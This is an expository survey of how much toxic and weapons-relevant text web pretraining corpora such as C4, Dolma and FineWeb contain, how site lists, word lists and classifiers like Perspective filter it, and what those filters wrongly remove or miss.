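# Diffuse and concentrated harmful content in web corpora, and what filtering can remove

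## Two kinds of harmful text and how a training corpus is filtered

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a large language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of text called the pretraining corpus. Most of the corpus comes from the open web, so it includes abuse, threats and some technical material that could help a person do serious damage. Pretraining data filtering means removing such text before training starts. How well this works depends a good deal on how the unwanted text is distributed across the corpus.

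A filter for harmful text may also delete harmless documents. Suppose a newspaper report on a harassment trial quotes the insult that the defendant shouted at a neighbour. The same words appear in many abusive comments, so a filter for abuse may delete the report. A journal paper on how a virus enters the cells it infects is close in subject to a small technical literature that someone trying to make biological weapons might want to read, so a filter for weapons-relevant biology may delete the paper.

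### From web crawl to corpus

The raw material for a training corpus is usually Common Crawl, an archive of over 250 billion web pages collected since 2007. Commercial developers rarely say what they do with it. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe in unusual detail how they built an open English corpus of the same name. The corpus contains about 4.4 billion documents, each typically one web page reduced to plain text. Together they hold about 3 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Roughly four-fifths of the tokens come from web pages. The rest come from code, Reddit posts, books, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, with the papers supplying little more than 2% of the total.

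Most of a crawl never reaches the corpus. Soldaini and colleagues kept only pages that a language detector scored at 0.5 or higher for English, which removed 61.7% of the data by size. They then dropped paragraphs that recur across pages, mostly headers and navigation menus. Those two steps shrank 175 terabytes to about 28. Next, they removed duplicates. Repeated web addresses accounted for 53.2% of the remaining documents, and exact copies for 14.9% of what was left after that. They then filtered for quality with hand-written rules, such as deleting any paragraph that does not end in punctuation. (They dislike the word "quality" here because they consider the criteria behind such rules fundamentally ideological.) After that, they ran content filters for toxic language and personal data, and then removed repeated paragraphs one last time.

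Newer pipelines follow much the same plan. *Olmo 3* (2025) starts from 252.6 billion documents and filters them with simple rules before deduplication. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts text, blocks known malicious sites, checks the language and removes duplicates, with a dedicated classifier for sensitive content partway through.

Quality filtering mostly doesn't remove harmful text. Soldaini and colleagues found that their quality, content and deduplication filters overlapped very little in what they removed. This is about what one would expect, since an insult can be well punctuated, and a virology paper is the kind of orderly prose that quality rules are meant to keep.

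Many developers end pretraining with a shorter stage, called annealing or midtraining, that uses a larger share of specialised text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500 billion tokens of web text, in about 410 million documents, and then on 50 billion tokens of a more specialised mixture. Half of that mixture was also web text, and 23% was academic papers. Technical biology can therefore be rare in the main corpus but fairly common in the annealing mixture, and a developer who filters only the web crawl will miss the data where it is most concentrated.

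### Diffuse and concentrated content

Kinds of harmful text range from diffuse to concentrated, depending on how many documents contain them and how sharply those documents differ from the rest of the corpus. Diffuse content appears at low density in many types of documents across many sites, and little about those documents helps predict that they contain it. Concentrated content is mostly found in a small set of documents that can be identified by their subject, vocabulary or source.

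Toxic language, meaning abusive, hateful or demeaning text, lies towards the diffuse end. It appears in forum threads and comment sections, but also in novels, song lyrics, court reports and articles about abuse. Estimates of its share depend heavily on who measures it and how. Biothreat proxy knowledge is more concentrated. It is biology that is close to weapons-relevant knowledge but harmless in itself, which researchers use to study filtering without handling the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that such precise knowledge comes from only a small subset of training documents, and that this is partly why filtering suppresses it better than it suppresses a tendency to be rude.

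Diffuse and concentrated harmful content are ends of a scale, and how common the content is doesn't determine how easy it is to find. Pornography is common but still fairly easy to find, because much of it is on dedicated sites. A coded slur used on only a few forums is rare, and almost impossible for outsiders to recognize. How easily harmful text can be distinguished also depends on what it is compared with. A paper on modifying viruses is easy to tell apart from a recipe, but much harder to tell apart from a paper on vaccines.

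### Site lists, word lists and classifiers

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) sort commonly used filters into three types by whether they use web addresses, word lists or a trained model's scores.

Filtering by site list requires the least computation. The developer drops every page whose address appears on a list of unwanted sites. This method was used for the FineWeb corpus and for the training data of Meta's Llama 3. Soldaini and colleagues applied the idea within Reddit and excluded 26,123 forums that were banned or sexually explicit. A site list can work well against pornography, but it does not catch an insult in the comments under a recipe. Citing earlier research, Arnett and colleagues report that blocking pornographic sites also reduces the amount of LGBTQ+ text and of text in African American English.

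A word list, or blocklist, acts on the text itself. For C4, a web corpus that many later models drew on, the developers removed every document that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. That rule would remove our court report and an essay on the history of a slur. Arnett and colleagues found, for example, that in one set of historical newspapers, a listed insult for women always referred to a female dog or some other animal. Developers can soften the rule by requiring more evidence. The makers of ROOTS, a multilingual corpus, dropped texts only where the proportion of words associated with pornographic spam was high, and O'Brien and colleagues required at least two blocked terms before flagging a document.

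A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely each text is to be the unwanted kind. The developer removes texts that score above a chosen threshold. Unlike a word list, a classifier can in principle take the surrounding words into account, but its accuracy is limited by its training examples. When Arnett and colleagues ran a classifier built for modern web text on scanned historical documents, it tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and seemed oversensitive to words such as "fear" and "army".

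The types of filter are easy to combine. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist to pick out suspicious documents and, in some versions of their filter, a classifier to decide which of those to remove. This saves computation, because looking up words in hundreds of millions of documents takes far less of it than running a neural network over them.

With any filter, developers must also decide how much of a document to remove. The C4 rule deletes the whole document. Soldaini and colleagues deleted only the sentences that their toxicity classifiers scored above the threshold, so the court report would stay without the quotation. They replaced personal data such as email addresses with placeholders on web pages with five or fewer items, and removed pages with more than five. Removing parts makes sense when the harm is confined to a sentence in an otherwise useful page, though it can leave the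 text less coherent. It makes less sense for a technical paper, where the unwanted knowledge may appear throughout the methods, results and captions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed whole documents. They ran their classifier on long documents in chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

### Scoring a filter

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents and 20 of them are toxic, a prevalence of 2%. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 removes 30 documents, of which 15 are toxic. Its recall, the share of unwanted documents it removes, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are unwanted, is 15 out of 30, or 50%. The 5 toxic documents still in the corpus are the residue, and the 15 harmless documents removed are the collateral loss.

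Now the developer lowers the threshold to 0.1, so that weaker suspicion is enough:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 30 | 80 |
| Toxic documents among them | 15 | 19 |
| Recall | 75% | 95% |
| Precision | 50% | 24% |
| Residue | 5 | 1 |
| Collateral loss | 15 | 61 |

Filtering has now removed four more toxic documents, along with 46 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a model can learn from the toxic documents that remain. If a single one is enough to teach it something dangerous, 46 harmless pages are a small loss, but if the model will pick up rudeness from the remaining documents anyway, removing four more may help very little.

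A filter's precision falls when unwanted documents are rare. Suppose only 2 of the 1,000 documents are unwanted, and the filter makes mistakes on harmless text at the same rate as in the first column. It still removes about 15 harmless documents, so even if it catches both unwanted ones, its precision is about 12%. To filter rare content, a developer therefore needs a filter that almost never removes ordinary text, or must be willing to lose a lot of it. This is why it helps so much if the rare documents look different from the rest.

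For the same reason, a precision figure means little without knowing the mix of text it was measured on. O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on two labelled collections, and recall was 98% on both. Precision was 58% on the collection drawn from existing research datasets, and 44% once they added web documents that the blocklist had flagged.

### The Perspective API as a measure of toxicity

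Measuring any of these quantities requires someone to say which documents are unwanted. For toxic language, researchers have mostly relied on the Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. The user submits a short text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service and classed 29 of them as using it to filter pretraining data.

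Jigsaw will keep the service active until 31 December 2026 and offers no help with moving to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to rerun an old measurement, though Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed reference. Jigsaw's idea of toxicity will remain in use after the service closes because other filters depend on Jigsaw's data. For example, Soldaini and colleagues trained Dolma's toxicity classifiers on a Jigsaw collection of labelled comments.

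A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the text is twice as bad as one scoring 0.4. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike any web corpus. To count toxic documents, a researcher has to pick a threshold, often 0.7, so a figure such as "3% of this corpus is toxic" depends partly on that choice. Hartmann and colleagues complain that many papers never report which threshold they used.

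Text length also makes a corpus difficult to measure. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit that the published documentation omitted. The average web page in Dolma has roughly 2,600 characters (total size divided by number of pages), so a researcher who submitted whole pages would have scored only their openings. The scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model, and it did not announce every change. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known set of prompts in 2023, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

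The errors are also systematic. Perspective does not account for context, so it gives the insult in the court report the same score as the insult in the street. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that it over-flags African American English, LGBTQ+ content and reclaimed slurs, and that it misses hateful text that contains no hateful words. The over-flagging adds to the collateral loss, and the misses add to the residue. A developer who uses Perspective both to filter the corpus and to evaluate the trained model will not notice either problem.

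### WMDP-Bio as a measure of biothreat proxy knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests models with multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, is the standard test for that field. It has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. The questions cover six topics: dual-use virology, the history and nature of bioweapons, reverse genetics, pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, viral vectors, and wider access to such techniques.

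The benchmark's questions measure what a model knows, but they give no direct way to count documents in a corpus. For that, researchers use the labelled papers that came with the benchmark, of which 24,453 contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 cover general biology. A developer can train a classifier to distinguish the two sets and run it on all other documents.

Some of the questions can be answered correctly without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and when O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the answer options without the questions, all three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273. They therefore also report results on the other 868 questions, where a low score is better evidence of ignorance. Even a perfect score would show only that a model knows certain facts, not that it could help with a weapon.

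Nearly all the labelled papers are scientific articles, so a classifier trained on them may not recognise the same knowledge in a lecture transcript, a news story or an exam. O'Brien and colleagues tried to compensate by having a language model rewrite papers in those forms and by adding machine-labelled web documents to the training examples.

The two sets of papers are also probably easier to tell apart than weapons-relevant and general biology are in a real corpus. When Li and colleagues assembled the general set, they used keywords to exclude anything on the benchmark's topics, which removed many of the borderline cases that a filter would encounter in practice. The proxy set also includes papers from which they wrote the benchmark's questions. A filter trained on that set has learned from the sources of its own test, so its results on WMDP-Bio probably somewhat overstate how well it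 would detect weapons-relevant biology that nobody had labelled.

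## How much toxic text web corpora contain and where it sits

Published estimates of the toxic share of a web corpus mostly fall between 2% and 5%. This agreement is partly coincidental, because researchers have counted different things in different ways. Estimates for one corpus, C4, range from about 2% to 24%. The location of the toxic text also matters for filtering. In a corpus the size of Dolma, 2% is nearly 90 million documents. A blocklist of websites could remove most of them if they came from a few thousand sites, but not if they came from millions.

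### Early counts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) measured toxicity in WebText, OpenAI's training corpus for GPT-2, and in OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. Each contains about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The paper counted a page as toxic if the toxicity classifier Perspective scored it 0.5 or higher, which was true of 2.1% of pages in OpenWebText and 4.3% in WebText.

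WebText was more toxic than OpenWebText, even though OpenAI had excluded pages linked from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) and OpenWebText was built without such a list. Gehman and colleagues point out the contrast but do not explain it. The two corpora cover different periods and overlap by only about 29%, so the list may have reduced WebText's toxicity without making it the cleaner corpus.

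Most of the toxic pages in OpenWebText scored only slightly above the threshold of 0.5. Gehman and colleagues took roughly the most toxic 2% of pages for a separate experiment, and those pages averaged 0.59, so a threshold of 0.7 would have produced a much lower count. The count also depends on the label. Perspective scores threats and identity attacks separately, and 5.5% of OpenWebText pages reached 0.5 on each. It is odd that threats should be more common than toxic text in general, and the most likely explanation is that a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing on every label.

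Perspective's 501-character limit adds more uncertainty. The average OpenWebText page has about 4,750 characters (total size divided by number of pages), so if Gehman and colleagues submitted whole pages, they measured roughly the first tenth of an average page.

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) looked for hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl. They sampled 1% of the files from the November and December 2020 crawl, which left 5.8 million pages after they selected by language. According to *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a later paper on collections of images and captions, they put the level of hate speech at 4.02% to 5.24%, but found at least one hateful word or phrase on 17.78% of pages. By these figures, at least 70% of the pages with such a word or phrase were not hate speech.

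### Toxic pages and pages on toxic subjects

Both of these counts classify each document as either toxic or not, which can easily misclassify a news report on a riot. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, use three labels instead. A safe page has nothing to do with the harms they consider. A topical page, such as a news report or a clinic's guide to eating disorders, discusses one of those harms neutrally. A toxic page promotes one of those harms or helps someone carry it out.

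They apply the labels separately in five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation, conspiracy theories and political radicalization), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. These categories cover much more than the toxic language Perspective is meant to detect. For example, a guide to buying drugs online counts as toxic even if it is politely worded.

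Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with detailed instructions, to label a million English pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They tested the method on 491 pages that two experienced reviewers had labelled by hand. GPT-4o caught 79% of the toxic pages, with a precision of 87%. Perspective, run on the same pages in 500-character pieces, caught 51% with a precision of 80%. The results are specific to GPT-4o. With the same instructions, Google's Gemini 2 Flash caught 55% of the toxic pages, and a small version of DeepSeek's R1 caught 3%.

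GPT-4o did less well on hate and violence, with 61% recall and 73% precision. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that only report what somebody said or did, such as a court report that quotes an insult.

Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels to train HarmFormer, a much smaller classifier, because GPT-4o would be expensive to run on billions of pages. HarmFormer takes in up to 1,024 tokens, so it can classify a page of several hundred words as a whole. It labels the page safe, topical or toxic in each of the five categories. Mendu and colleagues tested it against GPT-4o's labels and found an overall precision of 88% and recall of 81%. These scores are slightly higher than GPT-4o's own, but they don't show that HarmFormer is more accurate, because any GPT-4o mistake it repeats counts as correct.

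HarmFormer is much better at detecting toxic sexual content (92% precision, 88% recall) than toxic hate and violence (59% precision, 44% recall). In the hate and violence category, it misses more than half of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled toxic. Most of its false alarms are again pages that report hateful or violent acts. On a separate collection of short texts from OpenAI, HarmFormer caught 84% of the toxic texts and Perspective caught 55%, but 82% of the texts Perspective flagged were toxic, compared with 64% for HarmFormer.

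Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels directly for the corpus counts. The table gives percentages of pages. A page can be toxic in more than one category, so the category percentages may add up to more than the figure in the last row.

| | Common Crawl, toxic | Common Crawl, topical | C4, toxic | C4, topical | FineWeb, toxic | FineWeb, topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
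| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Any category | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 10.6 |

Sexual content accounts for just over half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl. Mendu and colleagues write that explicit pornography makes up 78% of all toxic content, but their table rules that out, so they presumably mean 78% of the toxic sexual pages. C4 and FineWeb contain much less sexual content, and they describe 52% of it as subtler material, such as racy descriptions of people.

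Pornography dominates the toxic text in the raw crawl because the crawl still includes sites that specialise in it. C4's word list and FineWeb's site list remove much of it, but both miss a suggestive description of an actress on an ordinary celebrity site if it contains no listed word.

Filtering didn't reduce other kinds of toxic page in the same way. Excluding pages with toxic sexual content, 1.9% of Common Crawl is toxic, compared with 1.6% of C4 and 3.0% of FineWeb. FineWeb's share is higher because its developers removed a great deal of other text, including many shopping pages, which left a larger proportion of text about news, health, law and social questions. This also explains why topical pages are three times as common in FineWeb as in the raw crawl. The toxic share of a corpus can therefore rise during filtering even if every filter removes some toxic pages, because the total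 shrinks too.

GPT-4o's counts for C4 and FineWeb are probably less accurate than its results on the hand-labelled test set, because these corpora contain more topical pages relative to toxic ones. The ratio is about three to one, compared with about 1.3 to one in the test set. If GPT-4o mistakes topical pages for toxic ones at the same rate everywhere, its precision on C4 and FineWeb is below the 87% that Mendu and colleagues measured.

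Hate and violence, the category closest to toxic language, covers 0.2% of pages in Common Crawl, whereas Luccioni and Viviano estimated 4% to 5% for hate speech in the 2020 crawl. The toxic pages that GPT-4o missed account for little of this gap, most of which probably comes from a difference in what the two teams counted. Mendu and colleagues label a whole page by its intent, so a recipe with one abusive comment underneath would not count as promoting hatred. Their counts are useful for finding harmful pages, but they are a poor guide to how much abuse is scattered through harmless ones.

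### The same scores at different thresholds

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, scored all of C4 and the Pile with Perspective before training models on filtered versions of them. They used a version of C4 rebuilt without its word-list filter. The Pile is an 825-gigabyte collection from 22 sources, including web pages, books, scientific papers, legal texts and code. The table shows the percentage of each corpus that scored above a given threshold.

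| Threshold | C4 without its word list | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 14.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 24.2 | 19.3 |
| 0.3 | 39.2 | 39.9 |

Perspective's documentation recommends a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose. A researcher who followed that advice could describe this version of C4 as 5% toxic or as 39% toxic. The comparison between corpora also depends on the threshold. At 0.9, C4 has about twice as much toxic text as the Pile, and at 0.3 they are nearly equal.

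At the 0.5 threshold that Gehman and colleagues used, the figure for C4 is more than ten times theirs for OpenWebText. The pages themselves are unlikely to differ that much. Document length may explain part of the gap. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as usual, so they make up a larger share of the text than of the documents. If the 24% for C4 is a share of the text, the share of documents is probably closer to a tenth. How long documents are scored could matter even more. If a document gets the score of its worst passage, almost any long discussion thread will exceed a threshold that its average passage would not.

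The gap between this figure and the 2.1% that Mendu and colleagues found in C4 also has a simpler cause. They examined the corpus after its developers had deleted every page containing a word on a blocklist, and such pages made up 21.4% of the version that Longpre and colleagues scored.

Longpre and colleagues also built versions of C4 from crawls up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Toxicity scores were slightly lower in the later versions, so an old count may somewhat overstate the amount of toxic text in a newer crawl.

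### Books, news, forums and historical documents

Longpre and colleagues used the Pile's document labels to compare its sources. Books were the most profane, toxic and sexually explicit. Web text also had a high concentration of toxic language. Wikipedia had about half the average level of profanity.

Books also scored well on predicted quality, and across both corpora the highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than the less toxic ones. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this is because books combine well-edited sentences with strong language and erotic subjects. A developer who selects for good prose will therefore keep a lot of toxic language, and may increase its share.

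Gehman and colleagues also scored 100,000 random sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 books on which OpenAI had trained GPT-1, and 9.1% were toxic at a threshold of 0.5. This is a share of sentences, so it can't be compared with their 2.1% for OpenWebText, which is a share of pages. At that rate, a novel of 5,000 sentences would contain about 450 toxic ones, and a rule that deleted any book with a toxic sentence would delete nearly all novels. Many of those sentences must be dialogue in which one character threatens or insults another.

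News sites add toxic text to web corpora both by quoting abuse and by publishing their own. Gehman and colleagues matched pages in OpenWebText to published reliability ratings for news sites. Less reliable sites tended to have a higher proportion of toxic pages, but the correlation was moderate (−0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1). Unreliable sites were also less common in the corpus. Dropping them would remove some toxic pages along with a good deal of other reporting, and would leave the toxic pages on reputable sites.

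The evidence on forums is less direct. Gehman and colleagues traced which subreddits had linked to the pages in OpenWebText. At least 212,000 pages, about 3% of the corpus, had links from subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (a quarantined subreddit stays online with restricted access). GPT-2's training corpus contained at least 40,000 pages that users had shared on one quarantined political forum. Pages linked from banned or quarantined subreddits were much more often toxic than others. The count covers pages that forum members linked to, often news articles, and not their own posts, so it mostly reflects what hostile communities read. None of the corpus counts separates articles from the comments under them, so the share of toxic text in comment sections remains unclear.

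Historical documents are toxic in other ways. Arnett and colleagues studied 13 collections of public-domain books, newspapers and other texts in nine languages, taken from a larger corpus in which most texts date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They used Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to rate 2 million passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for prejudice about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A neutral mention of a stereotype or a violent act scored 0, while a passage that openly promoted hatred or called for violence scored 3. Slurs did not count by themselves, because the aim was to detect prejudice expressed in polite language.

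For each of the four kinds of prejudice, generally less than 5% of passages scored above 0. Violence was more common, though Llama 3.1 was sensitive to almost any description of a violent event. In every collection, at most 3% of passages received the highest score. American books and newspapers, French books and the Italian collection scored highest, mainly because of mild violence, and books had the most religious prejudice.

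These rates are rough. Arnett and colleagues labelled only 15 passages by hand as a standard for the models, and Claude 3 Haiku tended to give higher scores than Llama 3.1, while GPT-3.5 tended to give lower ones. Still, the results make it unlikely that prejudice in old texts is confined to a few notorious works. Filtering by a list of sites doesn't help here, because a single library archive may hold both a hateful editorial and the shipping news printed next to it.

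### What a site list would leave behind

None of these studies measured what share of toxic pages a site list would remove, but the figures from Mendu and colleagues allow a rough estimate for Common Crawl. If explicit pornography makes up 78% of the toxic sexual pages, it accounts for about 1.7% of all pages and about two-fifths of the toxic ones. A list that removed all of it would lower the toxic share from 4.1% to about 2.4%. A real list would miss the pornography on general-purpose hosting sites, but could remove some sites that sell drugs or promote fraud.

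FineWeb is a partial check on this estimate because its developers did use a site list. Toxic sexual pages are less than half as common in FineWeb as in the raw crawl, but 3.9% of its pages are still toxic in some way. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower toxicity of both C4 and FineWeb to keyword filters. Arnett and colleagues instead describe FineWeb's filter as a list of site addresses, which fits better with the amount of non-sexual toxic text that remained.

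Blocking hostile forums probably removes only a small share of toxic pages. Suppose that one in ten of the OpenWebText pages linked from banned or quarantined subreddits were toxic, nearly five times the rate in the whole corpus. Removing all of these linked pages would eliminate about a seventh of the corpus's toxic pages, and nine-tenths of the deleted pages would be non-toxic. WebText is consistent with this estimate, since 4.3% of its pages were toxic even though OpenAI had blocked offensive subreddits.

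Toxic text in English is diffuse mainly after adult sites are removed. Much of what remains is on sites that nobody would think to put on a blocklist. One example of toxic self-harm content given by Mendu and colleagues comes from a website about soundproofing. The toxic part of a page can also be very small. Gehman and colleagues split 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText in half and scored each half, and the two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.08). Toxic language was usually confined to one half of the sentence.

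Web text in other languages may differ from English. *Multimodal datasets* cites Caswell and colleagues' study of CCAligned, a collection of translated web pages in 119 languages drawn from Common Crawl. More than 10% of the content was pornographic in 11 of those languages, and the figure was 24% in one pairing of English with Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. A site list could remove a much larger share of the unwanted text in such languages than in English, if it includes the right sites.

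## What toxicity filters removed from C4 and Dolma, and what they missed

C4 and Dolma are documented in enough detail for other researchers to examine what C4's word list and Dolma's classifiers removed. Both methods removed a good deal of harmless text, and neither is well suited to detecting contempt expressed without rude words.

### C4's word list

C4's developers started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They dropped very short pages, lines without closing punctuation, and pages that a language detector did not confidently recognise as English. Then they applied the word list, a public collection of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". A single occurrence of a listed word was enough to delete a page, whatever its length or subject. The list's makers had wanted to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. Blocking the word "sex" does almost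 no harm in search suggestions, but in C4 it deleted pages about sex education.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (less than 8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The average removed document therefore had about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the average remaining document.

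Long pages are more likely to be removed because they have more chances to contain a listed word. If such a word occurred once in every 20,000 words of ordinary prose, a 400-word page would have a 2% chance of containing one, a 5,000-word essay a 22% chance, and a 100,000-word novel a chance of over 99%. The rule therefore removes essays and books at a higher rate than short product descriptions, even if the longer texts are no ruder per word.

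Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages and used an algorithm to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. Most of what the list deleted was therefore not pornography, though some of the other 69% may still have been harmful, since a page about politics can also be abusive.

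Of the 22 kinds of identity term that Dodge and colleagues also checked, words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with deletion, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. In a random sample of 50 deleted pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of these pages were offensive or sexual and that the list still deleted a lot of ordinary writing about gay people.

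The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to its most likely variety of English and counted how many pages in each variety the list had deleted. To classify the pages, they used a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, using the tweets' locations and US census data to associate vocabulary with ethnic groups.

| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages deleted |
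|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

About 250,000 pages in the finished corpus, or 0.07%, are in African American English, and the list had deleted roughly another 180,000. Those deletions were less than 1% of everything the list removed, so a developer who looked only at the overall totals would not notice them, but they are a serious loss for a model that has to learn the dialect from this corpus.

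The 42% may be somewhat too high for the dialect itself. The model was trained on tweets, so it may tend to label any informal page with a lot of swearing as African American English, and such pages are the most likely to contain a listed word. This seems unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold difference from White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists at all when building web corpora.

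### Dolma's two thresholds

Dolma's filter avoids some of these problems because it removes sentences instead of pages. It uses one classifier for hateful text and one for sexual text. When Soldaini and colleagues tested two thresholds for these classifiers, 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the web text and 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%.

If toxic and harmless sentences formed two separate groups, almost no sentences would score in a wide range between them. A developer could put the threshold anywhere in that range and remove nearly the same sentences. Soldaini and colleagues found that scores in Dolma cluster near 0 and near 1, which could indicate such a gap. A threshold of 0.4 lies between the clusters, so moving it to 0.3 or 0.5 might change little.

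About a quarter of the web text scored between 0.0004 and 0.4. Given where the scores cluster, most of it probably scored close to 0, meaning the classifiers rated it as almost certainly harmless. The stricter threshold cuts through the middle of this cluster. The gap between the clusters also reflects the classifiers more than the text, because a classifier trained on examples with only two labels often gives extreme scores, even to sentences that people would disagree about. Developers therefore can't use the scores alone to decide how much to remove.

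To choose a threshold, Soldaini and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) on text filtered at each threshold and on unfiltered text, for up to 150 billion tokens. They tested the models on eight benchmarks for abilities such as question answering and commonsense reasoning. The stricter filter generally gave better results than the looser one, even though it removed about five times as much text.

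This is evidence that heavy filtering doesn't always make a model less able. The models trained for the same number of tokens, so the stricter filter replaced about a third of the text with other text from the same crawl. If the removed sentences included a lot of spam, adult advertising and garbled comments, the replacements were probably more useful. A developer with more raw text than they can train on may therefore lose little by filtering strictly, and may even gain.

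Strict filtering can leave too little text for a large corpus. Soldaini and colleagues wanted two to three trillion tokens for Dolma, and their filters mostly removed different text, so the losses added up. They used the looser threshold to keep the corpus large enough. For later versions, they planned to start with more of Common Crawl and filter more strictly.

The result is for one small model size, and training stopped early. The benchmarks also aren't designed to test whether a model understands slang, recognises abuse or knows much about minorities, so the strict filter could have damaged any of these abilities without lowering the scores.

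### Models trained on filtered C4

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind looked for such damage in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They took C4, which had already been filtered with a word list, and removed every document whose Perspective score was above a threshold. They tried three thresholds and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each resulting version.

C4 had little openly toxic text left after word-list filtering. Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% of its documents scored 0.5 or higher on Perspective. Longpre and colleagues found 24% without the word list, a difference so large that the two teams probably also scored long documents differently. Welbl and colleagues filtered at thresholds much lower than 0.5, so most of what they removed was text that Perspective had rated as fairly harmless.

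The toxicity columns below come from a test by Gehman and colleagues, in which a model continues the opening of a sentence from the web 25 times. They show how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective, first for toxic openings and then for harmless ones. The last column shows accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context.

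| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic continuation, toxic opening | Toxic continuation, harmless opening | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 34.9% |

Filtering made the models less toxic by this measure, but the first step was the most efficient. Removing 15% of the documents lowered the rate for toxic openings by 24 percentage points and LAMBADA accuracy by less than two. Lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 35% of the documents, which lowered the rate by 15 points and LAMBADA accuracy by nine.

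The model trained with the strictest threshold predicted C4 text about as well as a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data, which was less than a third of its size. It did worse on LAMBADA than that smaller model, which scored 41.9%. One likely reason is that LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and a strict filter probably removes a lot of fiction because fiction tends to get high toxicity scores.

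These results may differ from Dolma's because the filters were different. Soldaini and colleagues removed at most about a third of the text, one sentence at a time, whereas Welbl and colleagues removed up to 78% of the documents. The first text a filter removes may be worse than average for training, but as the threshold falls, the filter begins to remove whole kinds of useful writing. The benchmarks also differed, and neither team tested the other's filter, so these experiments don't show where filtering starts to do more harm than good.

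Welbl and colleagues also had at least three people rate the toxicity of each of 300 continuations per model. On average, human ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the filtered models were less toxic. But for models with strong filtering, the raters disagreed with most of the high scores. For example, a model with filtered training data and filtered output produced a description of a Belgian-style beer and an advertisement for double bass lessons, and both scored above 0.8.

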